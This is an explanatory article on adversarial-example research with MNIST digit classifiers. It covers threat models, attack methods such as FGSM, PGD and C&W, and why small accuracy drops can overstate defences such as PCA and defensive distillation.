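# MNIST as a testbed for adversarial defences: what small accuracy drops do and do not establish

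## MNIST, adversarial examples and what an accuracy drop measures

MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It has been a standard test for image classifiers for more than twenty years and is usually the first test for defences against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, a neural network might label an altered picture of a 7 as a 3, although any person would still read it as a 7. A defence is a change to the network, its training or the processing of its inputs that is meant to prevent such errors. People who propose a defence usually report that the defended network loses less accuracy under attack than an undefended one. How much this comparison establishes depends on the dataset, the attack and what the percentages measure.

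### The dataset

*The MNIST Database*, the dataset's web page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels (784 in all) and a label from 0 to 9. The makers took black-and-white scans of digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, half written by Census Bureau employees and half by high-school students. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes, and centred it in the 28 × 28 frame. The files store pixel values from 0 to 255, where 255 is ink, and researchers studying adversarial examples usually rescale these to between 0 and 1.

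In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on defences.

The digits are also easy to classify. LeCun and his co-authors list an error rate of 12% for a plain linear classifier and 0.95% for LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained an undefended network to 99.5% accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods, reports 99.50% for ordinary training, or 50 mistakes in 10,000 images.

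The order of the test set matters to anyone who uses only part of it. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits back to their writers. The first 5,001 test images appear to come from high-school students and the rest from just 48 Census employees, whose much cleaner digits add little to the total error. The dataset's own page gives the two halves in the opposite order. If the reconstruction is right, a researcher who attacks only the first thousand test images to save time is using images from the harder half.

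Defence papers start with MNIST mainly because experiments on it take little work and computing power. The files need almost no preparation, and small networks are enough. Carlini and Wagner's network, for example, has four convolutional layers and two hidden layers of 200 units. Networks of this size train quickly, so researchers can try many variants of a defence. Anyone can also check the results by looking at an altered digit and judging whether it is still a 7. Some MNIST networks are even small enough for an exact analysis of every test image, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

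### What the attacker may change

A claim that a network resists adversarial examples means little until someone says which alterations count. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

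What the attacker may change usually comes down to one number, the perturbation budget ε. It is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The norms in common use give very different readings of the same alteration:

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | All 784 pixels move by 0.1 | All 784 pixels move by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 1 | 784 | 784 |
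| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 78.4 | 235.2 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 1 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Most MNIST results use the ℓ∞ norm, with ε at 0.1 or 0.3. A handwritten 7 might have ink at 1, background at 0 and a few edge pixels near 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise any background pixel to 0.1, lower any ink pixel to 0.9 and set an edge pixel anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The result looks like a slightly dirty photocopy. With ε = 0.3, the background can rise to 0.3 and the ink can fall to 0.7, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read the digit at that level. Solid ink also stays above 0.5 and clean background stays below it. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

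A perturbation budget has no meaning unless its norm is stated. A budget of 0.3 is generous in ℓ∞ but small in ℓ2, where flipping a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1 and the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is just under 9.

### Robust accuracy and the search for a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter: it is the share that the model classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. Write *f* for the model, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ for the *n* test images and their labels, and *S*(*xᵢ*) for the set of all images within the budget of *x*ᵢ. Then

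$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x') = y_i\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so one misclassified image in the allowed set makes the whole term 0.

Nobody can compute this by trying every allowed image. Even if pixels may take only the 256 stored grey levels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 leaves at least 26 choices for each of 784 pixels, which makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images around every digit. Researchers therefore search for images that the model misclassifies, and most of their attacks use the loss *L*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss.

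The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, uses that gradient once. It moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. At a budget of 0.25 this single step made a simple softmax classifier err on 99.9% of MNIST test images, and a stronger network of a type called maxout on 89.4%. But the step is only as good as the assumption behind it, that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. Where the loss curves, one long jump can land somewhere harmless.

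Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and looks at the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The search usually starts at a random point within the budget, and careful testers repeat it from several such points. The step size and number of steps matter because they limit how far the search can go. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, a pixel needs thirty steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget, so a ten-step run cannot reach most of the allowed region.

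Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (the C&W attack) turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for an error, whereas C&W looks for the smallest change δ that causes the error. For a target label *t* it minimises

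$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big)$$

where this *f* is a penalty (no longer the model) and *Z* holds the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty reaches zero once the target label's score has caught up with all the others. A binary search finds a constant *c* that balances the two terms, and a change of variables based on the tanh function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. On their undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean ℓ2 change of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong label and 6.03 to reach the hardest. Distances like these convert into accuracies at any budget: one counts the images whose smallest known adversarial change is larger than ε.

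### Why an attack gives an upper bound and a proof a lower one

When run on a digit that the model classifies correctly, any of these attacks may find an allowed image that the model gets wrong. That digit then does not count towards robust accuracy, and no later experiment can change this. If the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed one, and the result does not show which.

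Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after one attack with one setting. It includes every robust image, plus every non-robust image on which the attack failed, so it is always at least as high as robust accuracy.

A proof approaches from the other side. A verifier, a program that reasons about the whole allowed set at once, calculates a limit on how far any wrong label's score could rise above the correct one. If even that limit is below zero, no adversarial example exists for the digit. If the limit is too loose, or the program runs out of time, the digit gets no certificate, although it may be perfectly robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a correct prediction and such a proof, so

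$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}$$

For a few MNIST networks, the exact accuracy under attack is known, not just upper and lower bounds. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem in which yes-or-no variables record whether each uncertain unit of the network is on or off. Solving it for all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processor cores. One convolutional network had an accuracy of 88.60% on clean images and 77.30% under PGD with ε = 0.3. The best earlier proof method guaranteed 64.97% at that ε, and the exact figure was 74.21%, so PGD had failed to find existing adversarial examples for 309 digits. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the accuracy under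 PGD was almost ten points above the exact figure.

PGD is a strong attack, and weaker ones can overstate a network's robustness by far more. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares several attacks on one undefended MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.09. The network kept 46.7% accuracy against one run of DAA, 33.2% against DeepFool, and 12.8% against PGD with 100 restarts. Testing with DAA alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by a factor of more than three.

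An ordinary test score may be too high or too low because of the sample, but it is right on average. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that accuracy measured with an attack is always biased in the model's favour. Adding test images does not correct this bias, which only a better search for adversarial examples can do.

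Lower bounds can be too low to be useful. Mao and colleagues tested a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which adversarial examples are recomputed as the network learns. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 93.83% under a strong set of attacks, but its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier failed on each of the first ten digits within the limit of 1,000 seconds per digit. These failures are not evidence that adversarial examples exist for those digits. A network trained with TAPS, a method meant to make proofs feasible, had a certified accuracy of 93.95% and an accuracy under attack of 94.66%, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Proofs still generally require a lot of computation, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe hard cases as often infeasible with a reasonable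 amount of it.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model and its defence. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, which often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. An adaptive attack is designed specifically against the defence under test. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as central to any evaluation. They argue that existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may fail on a new one for accidental reasons.

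An attacker with full knowledge of a model can also use transfer attacks, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack. If a transfer attack causes more errors than a white-box attack, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples. This happened to a small degree in the paper that introduced FGSM. After adversarial training, the maxout network misclassified 17.9% of images when FGSM attacked it directly, and 19.6% when the adversarial examples came from the original, undefended network. When white-box attacks fail this way, a common cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

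Transfer attacks are also misleading when they are the only test. Uesato and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy hardly changes under a transfer attack, even though its true robust accuracy is 0%.

### The accuracy drop and what it might support

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy. Attacked accuracy can only overestimate accuracy under the strongest possible attack, so the drop is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. The drop also doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. A program that answers "1" to every image has a drop of zero under every attack, but is right only about a tenth of the time.

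Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. In Mao and colleagues' figures for ε = 0.3, the TAPS network's accuracy falls from 98.56% to 94.66% under attack, a drop of 3.90 points. The accuracy of a network trained with EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training, falls from 99.51% to 95.02%, or 4.49 points. Ranking the networks by their drops favours TAPS, even though EDAC is more accurate under attack. The two networks also faced different attacks, and the 0.36-point gap in attacked accuracy may be noise. A drop is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attack's settings.

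Suppose a paper reports a two-point drop in accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A reader might take this to support any of four claims.

1. This attack failed. The claim concerns one run of one procedure, and the reported number is enough to establish it, provided that the code did what its author intended.
2. This model is robust within this budget. Now the claim covers every image in the allowed set. A proof can establish it for the test digits. Failed attacks can only make it more believable, and they do so in proportion to how hard somebody tried to break this particular defence.
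3. The method works on MNIST. This is about a recipe and no longer about one set of weights, so it takes several networks trained from different random starts. It may be true for reasons peculiar to nearly black-and-white images.
4. The method works in general. MNIST alone cannot show this, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* warns that results on it do not always carry over to harder tasks. The adversarial training that kept 93.83% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 kept 35.93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 8/255, about a tenth as large.

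## Linear and very small models: threes against sevens

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst change to an image, so no search is needed. One attack using that formula is enough to determine how robust the model is. If an accuracy drop is still misleading, the cause is something other than a weak attack.

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, to tell threes from sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits, and 99% after FGSM had moved every pixel by 0.25. The ten-class version of this model, the softmax classifier, misclassified 99.9% of test images under FGSM at the same perturbation size.

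### The worst change to a linear score

Logistic regression computes a score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* for an image *x*, where *w* holds one weight per pixel and *b* is a constant. The model predicts "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative. The label *y* is +1 for a true 3 and −1 for a true 7, so the model is right when *y f*(*x*) is positive.

The attacker adds a change δ in which no entry is larger than ε. This shifts the score by *w*·δ, the sum of the products *w*ᵢδᵢ. No product can exceed ε|*w*ᵢ| in size, and the attacker can reach that limit for every pixel at once by choosing δᵢ = −*y* ε sgn(*w*ᵢ). Therefore

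$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,f(x) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The model withstands the whole budget exactly when *y f*(*x*) is greater than ε‖*w*‖₁, so the ℓ∞ distance from a correctly classified image to the boundary is |*f*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖₁. In the ℓ2 norm, the most efficient change runs parallel to *w*, and the distance is |*f*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖₂.

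FGSM finds this worst change in one step. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−*y f*(*x*))), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −*y w* times a positive number, so the gradient's sign is −*y* sgn(*w*), the attacker's best choice.

Suppose that all 784 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that an image has a score of 1. Then ‖*w*‖₁ = 7.84 and ‖*w*‖₂ = 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 1/7.84, or about 0.13, and the ℓ2 distance is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. The same altered image lies at both distances, because changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.13 gives a Euclidean distance of about 3.6. Each pixel change lowers the score by only about 0.0013, but together they lower it from 1 to 0.

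A second model could put the same total weight on only 100 pixels, at 0.0784 each. ‖*w*‖₁ is still 7.84, so the ℓ∞ distance is still 0.13, but the ℓ2 distance falls to 1.3. An attacker who can turn pixels fully on or off needs to change only 13 of them, compared with 100 for the first model. If the two models gave every image the same score, they would look equally robust under FGSM at every budget, but the second would be far weaker against ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks.

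The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, so attack code often clips the result to that range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes such an option. Clipped FGSM is still the worst-case change to a linear model's input, because each pixel contributes to the score separately, but it changes the score by less than ε‖*w*‖₁. Most MNIST pixels are at 0 or 1, so they can move in only one direction. If half the pixels in the first example cannot move in the harmful direction, the ℓ∞ distance doubles to about 0.26.

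### Rescaling the weights, and what weight decay does

Multiplying *w* and *b* by 10 raises the score in the example to 10 and ‖*w*‖₁ to 78.4, so the distance is still 0.13. The predictions don't change either. But the model's probability for the correct digit rises from 73% to 99.995%, and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. Low loss and high confidence are therefore not evidence of robustness, even in a model this simple.

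*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) points out that small weights alone cannot make a linear model robust. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, helps indirectly, by changing the direction of the weight vector *w*. When the weights are large, digits already on the correct side add almost nothing to the loss, so a few digits that are hard to classify determine the boundary. Keeping the weights small gives every digit some influence, and the boundary settles roughly midway between the average 3 and the average 7.

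Galloway, Tanay and Taylor reran the threes-and-sevens test to see how much this mattered. They set one model's initial weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, then trained it with mild weight decay. They started other models from random weights and used a much stronger penalty on either the squared weights (ℓ2) or their absolute values (ℓ1).

| Linear model for threes and sevens | Clean error | FGSM error at ε = 0.25 |
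|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (the 2014 result) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average-digit start, mild ℓ2 weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, strong ℓ2 weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, strong ℓ1 weight decay | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

A standard training penalty reduced error under attack by about 40 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.4 points. A defence that does no better than this against the 99% baseline deserves little credit.

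The last row has the lowest error under attack in the table, but it is the most misleading. Training on FGSM examples left the model with large weights on only a few pixels, much like the second model in the worked example. Galloway and colleagues then set roughly 20 pixels to full ink at the positions of the most extreme weights, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The undefended model held up well against this attack, and the model with mild weight decay did reasonably well against both this attack and FGSM. Raising the ℓ1 penalty much further reduced the FGSM error to 25%, but they did not interpret this as robustness. They argue that a single score is not very informative even where FGSM is exact, and they prefer to plot accuracy against a growing budget for attacks in several norms.

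In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity studied the same two digits with a range of ℓ2 penalties. The average distance to the boundary was greatest when the penalty was as large as possible, while clean accuracy tended to fall as the penalty rose. Distance also took much longer than accuracy to level off during training. Most people choose the penalty by clean accuracy and stop training when accuracy stops improving, so their undefended models are more fragile than they need to be. Comparing a defence with such a model exaggerates the defence's benefit.

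They also tested whether the number of pixels matters. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial vulnerability to high dimension. With *n* weights of average size *m*, an attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε*mn*, which grows with *n*. Megyeri and his co-authors object that larger images also lie further apart, by a factor of √*n*. They resized the digits to between 10 × 10 and 36 × 36 pixels and divided each distance by √*n*, and the results for the different sizes were nearly the same. So on these two digits, extra pixels alone did not make the model more fragile.

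High dimension makes a robust boundary harder to find. For the point whose *n* coordinates are all 1, the best boundary through the origin is √*n* away, or 28 for an MNIST-sized image. A boundary with random weights of +1 and −1 is less than 1 away on average. Training starts from something like the random boundary and can separate the classes long before the boundary gets near the best one.

### What thresholding adds

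*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a way to tell whether the 99% error comes from the linear model or from threes and sevens being too close together at ε = 0.25. If the attacker can turn a 3 and a 7 into the same image, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Pairing off as many such digits as possible gives the lowest error under attack that any classifier could have on those images.

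At ε = 0.25, an adversary can turn two digits into the same image only if no pixel differs between them by more than 0.5. A 3 and a 7 nearly always differ by 1 at some pixel, where one has solid ink and the other is blank. Practically all errors at this ε are therefore due to the model rather than to overlap between the classes.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, explain what the linear model lacks. They study an artificial dataset loosely based on MNIST, in which each of *d* pixels is −1 or +1. The two classes have opposite patterns, and each pixel matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

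With 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, each pixel is right 60% of the time. The natural linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of +1 or −1 according to the pattern. An answer is correct when *y f*(*x*) is positive. Here *y f*(*x*) averages 2τ*d*, about 157, with a standard deviation of about 27, so the classifier almost never misclassifies a clean image. But ‖*w*‖₁ is 784, so an adversary who changes each pixel by 0.2 can lower *y f*(*x*) by about 157, which causes about half the images to be misclassified. That change is only 0.1 per pixel on MNIST's scale from 0 to 1.

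Thresholding, which here sets each pixel to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, removes every change smaller than 1, or 0.5 on MNIST's 0-to-1 scale. The same linear classifier is then as accurate under attacks below that size as on clean images. A linear model cannot remove these changes on its own, whatever its weights, because its score changes in proportion to the change in a pixel, however small.

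The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues express this in terms of how much data a learner needs. If τ is at least a constant times *d*^(−1/4), a single training image is enough for a clean error of 1%. To do much better than guessing on robust error, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²*d*/log *d* images. If ε exceeds 3τ, no linear classifier achieves a small robust error, however many images it is trained on. With thresholding, one image is again enough for any ε below 1.

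Thresholding works here because the pixels take only two values. Schmidt and his co-authors also analysed a dataset in which pixel values follow a bell curve around each class's average, and no similar trick exists for it. Every learning method, linear or not, needs on the order of ε²√*d* images to be robust on that dataset (up to a logarithmic factor), even when one image is enough for good clean accuracy.

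Results on real images matched the two models' predictions. On MNIST, Schmidt and his colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholding filters, and the network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. At ε = 0.1, a network with these filters and ordinary training came close to the best published results of the time. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and his colleagues suspect that many successful MNIST defences work through thresholding, whether or not they were designed to. If so, the success of those defences on MNIST is weak evidence that they would work on photographs.

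### One gradient step on a deep network

The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, but in a deep network it may change several times between an image and the edge of the perturbation budget, so a single step is no longer necessarily the best attack. If an FGSM attack fails, that shows only that the network labels one image in the allowed set correctly.

The gap between the softmax classifier's 99.9% error and the maxout network's 89.4% is not good evidence that the maxout network is more robust. The single-step attack may have missed adversarial examples for some or all of the remaining 10.6% of images.

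Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, show how much a one-step attack can understate a network's vulnerability. They attacked a small undefended network with two hidden layers of 100 units, using an ℓ2 version of the one-step attack. At a budget of 1.0, it succeeded on 41% of the digits, compared with about 65% for the C&W attack. At 1.5, the figures were 72% and 90%. They warn against comparing this network's one-step results with those of their linear models, which faced an optimal attack.

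Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM, a one-step attack, at a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. They also mention an earlier defence reported to have 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. That cannot be its robust accuracy, since no classifier can do better than guessing at a budget of 0.5 or more.

One-step attacks are still in use. *Concave Certificates* (2026) tests a theory of adversarial learning on 1,000 MNIST training images, using one-step adversarial examples in three norms and ten runs for each budget. The experiment measures how the gap between training and test accuracy varies with the network's width, depth and input size. The results apply to the one-step attack and may not hold for the worst change to an image that the budget allows.

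### Networks too small for adversarial training

A deep network can in principle do the thresholding that a linear model cannot. Whether training finds this solution depends partly on the network's size. Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version on clean digits, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples at ε = 0.3.

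Small networks that classified digits well after clean training gave the same answer to every image after PGD training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured this collapse in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*. Their smallest network had 98.25% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack after ordinary training. After PGD training, both figures were 11.35%. A network that always answers "1" would score exactly that, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are ones.

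The collapse follows from what the training minimises. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, whatever the attacker does. An accurate but fragile network might give the correct digit a probability of 1% on an adversarial example, for a loss of 4.6. If training cannot make the network both accurate and robust, ignoring the image gives a lower loss.

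Ye and his co-authors showed that a network this small can hold a fairly robust classifier, at least by the standard of their attack. They trained a network four times as wide against PGD, removing filters during training until it reached the small size. The resulting network had 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% accuracy under attack. Training a network of that size from scratch fails to produce such a classifier, even with starting weights inherited from the larger network.

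Other work broadly supports the link with size:

- Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated the experiment over a wider range of networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and reached the same conclusion.
- *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) reads the original MNIST plot as a jump from roughly 10% to roughly 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters. The paper relates this to a general theory of how many parameters robustness requires, in a discussion that it calls highly speculative.
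- *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) reports a limit to the benefit. There, training aimed at proofs of robustness at ε = 0.1, and the robust error fell from 6.51% for the narrowest network to 4.79% for one eight times as wide. At sixteen times the width it rose again to 5.27%, which the paper puts down to overfitting.

Galloway and colleagues dispute the advice to keep adding capacity. Their FGSM-trained linear model had very little capacity but still resisted the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack surprisingly well. They think extra capacity mostly helps a network fit one threat model at the expense of others. Their test used two classes and a budget of 0.25, which is easier than ten classes at 0.3, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other.

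Network size can decide which defence wins a comparison. A defence compared with PGD training on a very small network may win by a huge margin because the PGD-trained network has collapsed. On a network four times as wide, PGD training could win instead.

### A threefold gain over a weak baseline

Bhagoji and colleagues' 2017 defence grew out of the linear case. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, called components, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The first components capture the broad shape of the digits. The last ones hardly vary, so a classifier needs large weights to use them, which an attacker can exploit. The defence trains the classifier on only the first *k* components.

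The defence worked well for a linear support vector machine (SVM). With 80 components, the SVM's clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%, while the ℓ2 change needed to fool it on half the test set rose from 0.16 to 0.95 under an optimal attack with full knowledge of the defence. On the network with two hidden layers of 100 units, keeping 40 components cut the success rate of the C&W attack at a budget of 1.0 from about 65% to 29.5%. Bhagoji and his colleagues aimed a strong attack at the defended model, which many defence papers of the time did not do.

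The problem was what they compared the defence with. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which tests this defence and nine others, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the small network 26 times, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The version with 25 components was the hardest to attack. The mean ℓ2 change that the C&W attack needed was nearly three times as large for this version as for the one that kept all 784.

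But the defended network was less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence. The ordinary network was also more accurate, at 99.5%, compared with 97% or slightly higher for the PCA networks with more than 25 components.

The threefold gain was real, but it supports only the claim that discarding components makes this particular fully connected network harder to attack. Using the defence is justified only if the defended model beats the best ordinary model available, both on clean accuracy and under attack.

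The defence might still have been sound, with the fully connected network limiting its effect. Carlini and Wagner tested this with a variant that Bhagoji and his colleagues had described but not adopted. It reduces each image to its first *k* principal components and then converts it back into an ordinary image, so that a convolutional network can take it as input. When both networks had the same architecture, the defended one reached 99% clean accuracy and was no more robust than the undefended one. Bhagoji and his colleagues had already noted only a marginal gain on a convolutional network, and suggested that PCA removes the local detail that such networks rely on.

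## Defensive distillation: a defence that stopped one attack

Defensive distillation disabled only the attack its inventors tested it against, and adversarial examples remained at almost the same distance from the original digits. The PCA defence had looked good because its inventors compared it with a weak network, whereas defensive distillation was tested on a strong network with and without the defence. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%.

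### The method and its reported success

In ordinary distillation, a small network learns to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave both networks the same design and aimed for robustness instead of compression. Their method relies on the softmax, the function that turns a network's logits *z* into probabilities, with an added constant *T* called the temperature:

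$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. If there were only two digits and their logits were 5 and 0, the probabilities would be 99.3% and 0.7% at *T* = 1, but about 51% and 49% at *T* = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the usual labels at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
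3. Train a new network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the new network, the distilled one, to classify images.

Papernot and his co-authors reasoned that training on ordinary labels makes a network overconfident, while the teacher's probabilities also carry information about which digits look alike. They expected the distilled network to respond more smoothly to small changes in its input, leaving an attacker smaller gradients to exploit.

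They tested defensive distillation with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. JSMA uses gradients to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong label, sets them to full intensity and repeats, up to a limit of 112 pixels. They took 100 random MNIST test images and aimed each one at all nine wrong labels, which made 900 attempts per network.

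| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 82.23% |
| 5 | 24.67% |
| 10 | 6.78% |
| 20 | 1.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% |

At *T* = 100, only 4 of the 900 attempts succeeded, compared with 863 on the undefended network. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 99.51% without distillation to 99.05% at *T* = 20. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. These differences are far too large to be noise, and success fell steeply as the temperature rose, so distillation did cause the fall in attack success. However, this does not establish that the distilled networks were robust.

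Papernot and colleagues also estimated how much of an image an attacker has to change, and the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 14.08%. However, they used the same attack, which could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of an MNIST image. An average so close to that limit probably reflects the point at which the attack stopped.

### Why the attack stopped working

Training at a temperature of 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax. To give confident answers, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed this on their own copy of the defence. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 in the undefended network and 482 in the distilled one. Once the temperature is set back to 1, these logits enter the softmax at full size.

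If an ordinary network's logit for "7" is 5 higher than its logit for "1", and the other digits are ignored, the network gives "1" a probability of 0.7%. In the distilled network the gap is about 500, so the probability of "1" is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a probability of exactly 0 for "1" and exactly 1 for "7".

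JSMA needs to know how each probability responds to each logit. At *T* = 1, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j\big)$$

For the ordinary network's "7", this gives 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.007, which is small but usable. For the distilled network it gives 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the other combinations are zero too. The attack multiplies these numbers by a pixel's effect on the logits to get the pixel's effect on the probabilities. The result is zero for all 784 pixels, so the attack has no basis for choosing among them.

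Attacks that use the gradient of the loss have the same problem. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the label, which is now 1 − 1 or 0 − 0, so the gradient is zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image. The tester then records the network's clean accuracy as its accuracy under attack.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so it does not move the boundary between the digits, just as larger weights did not move it for the linear model.

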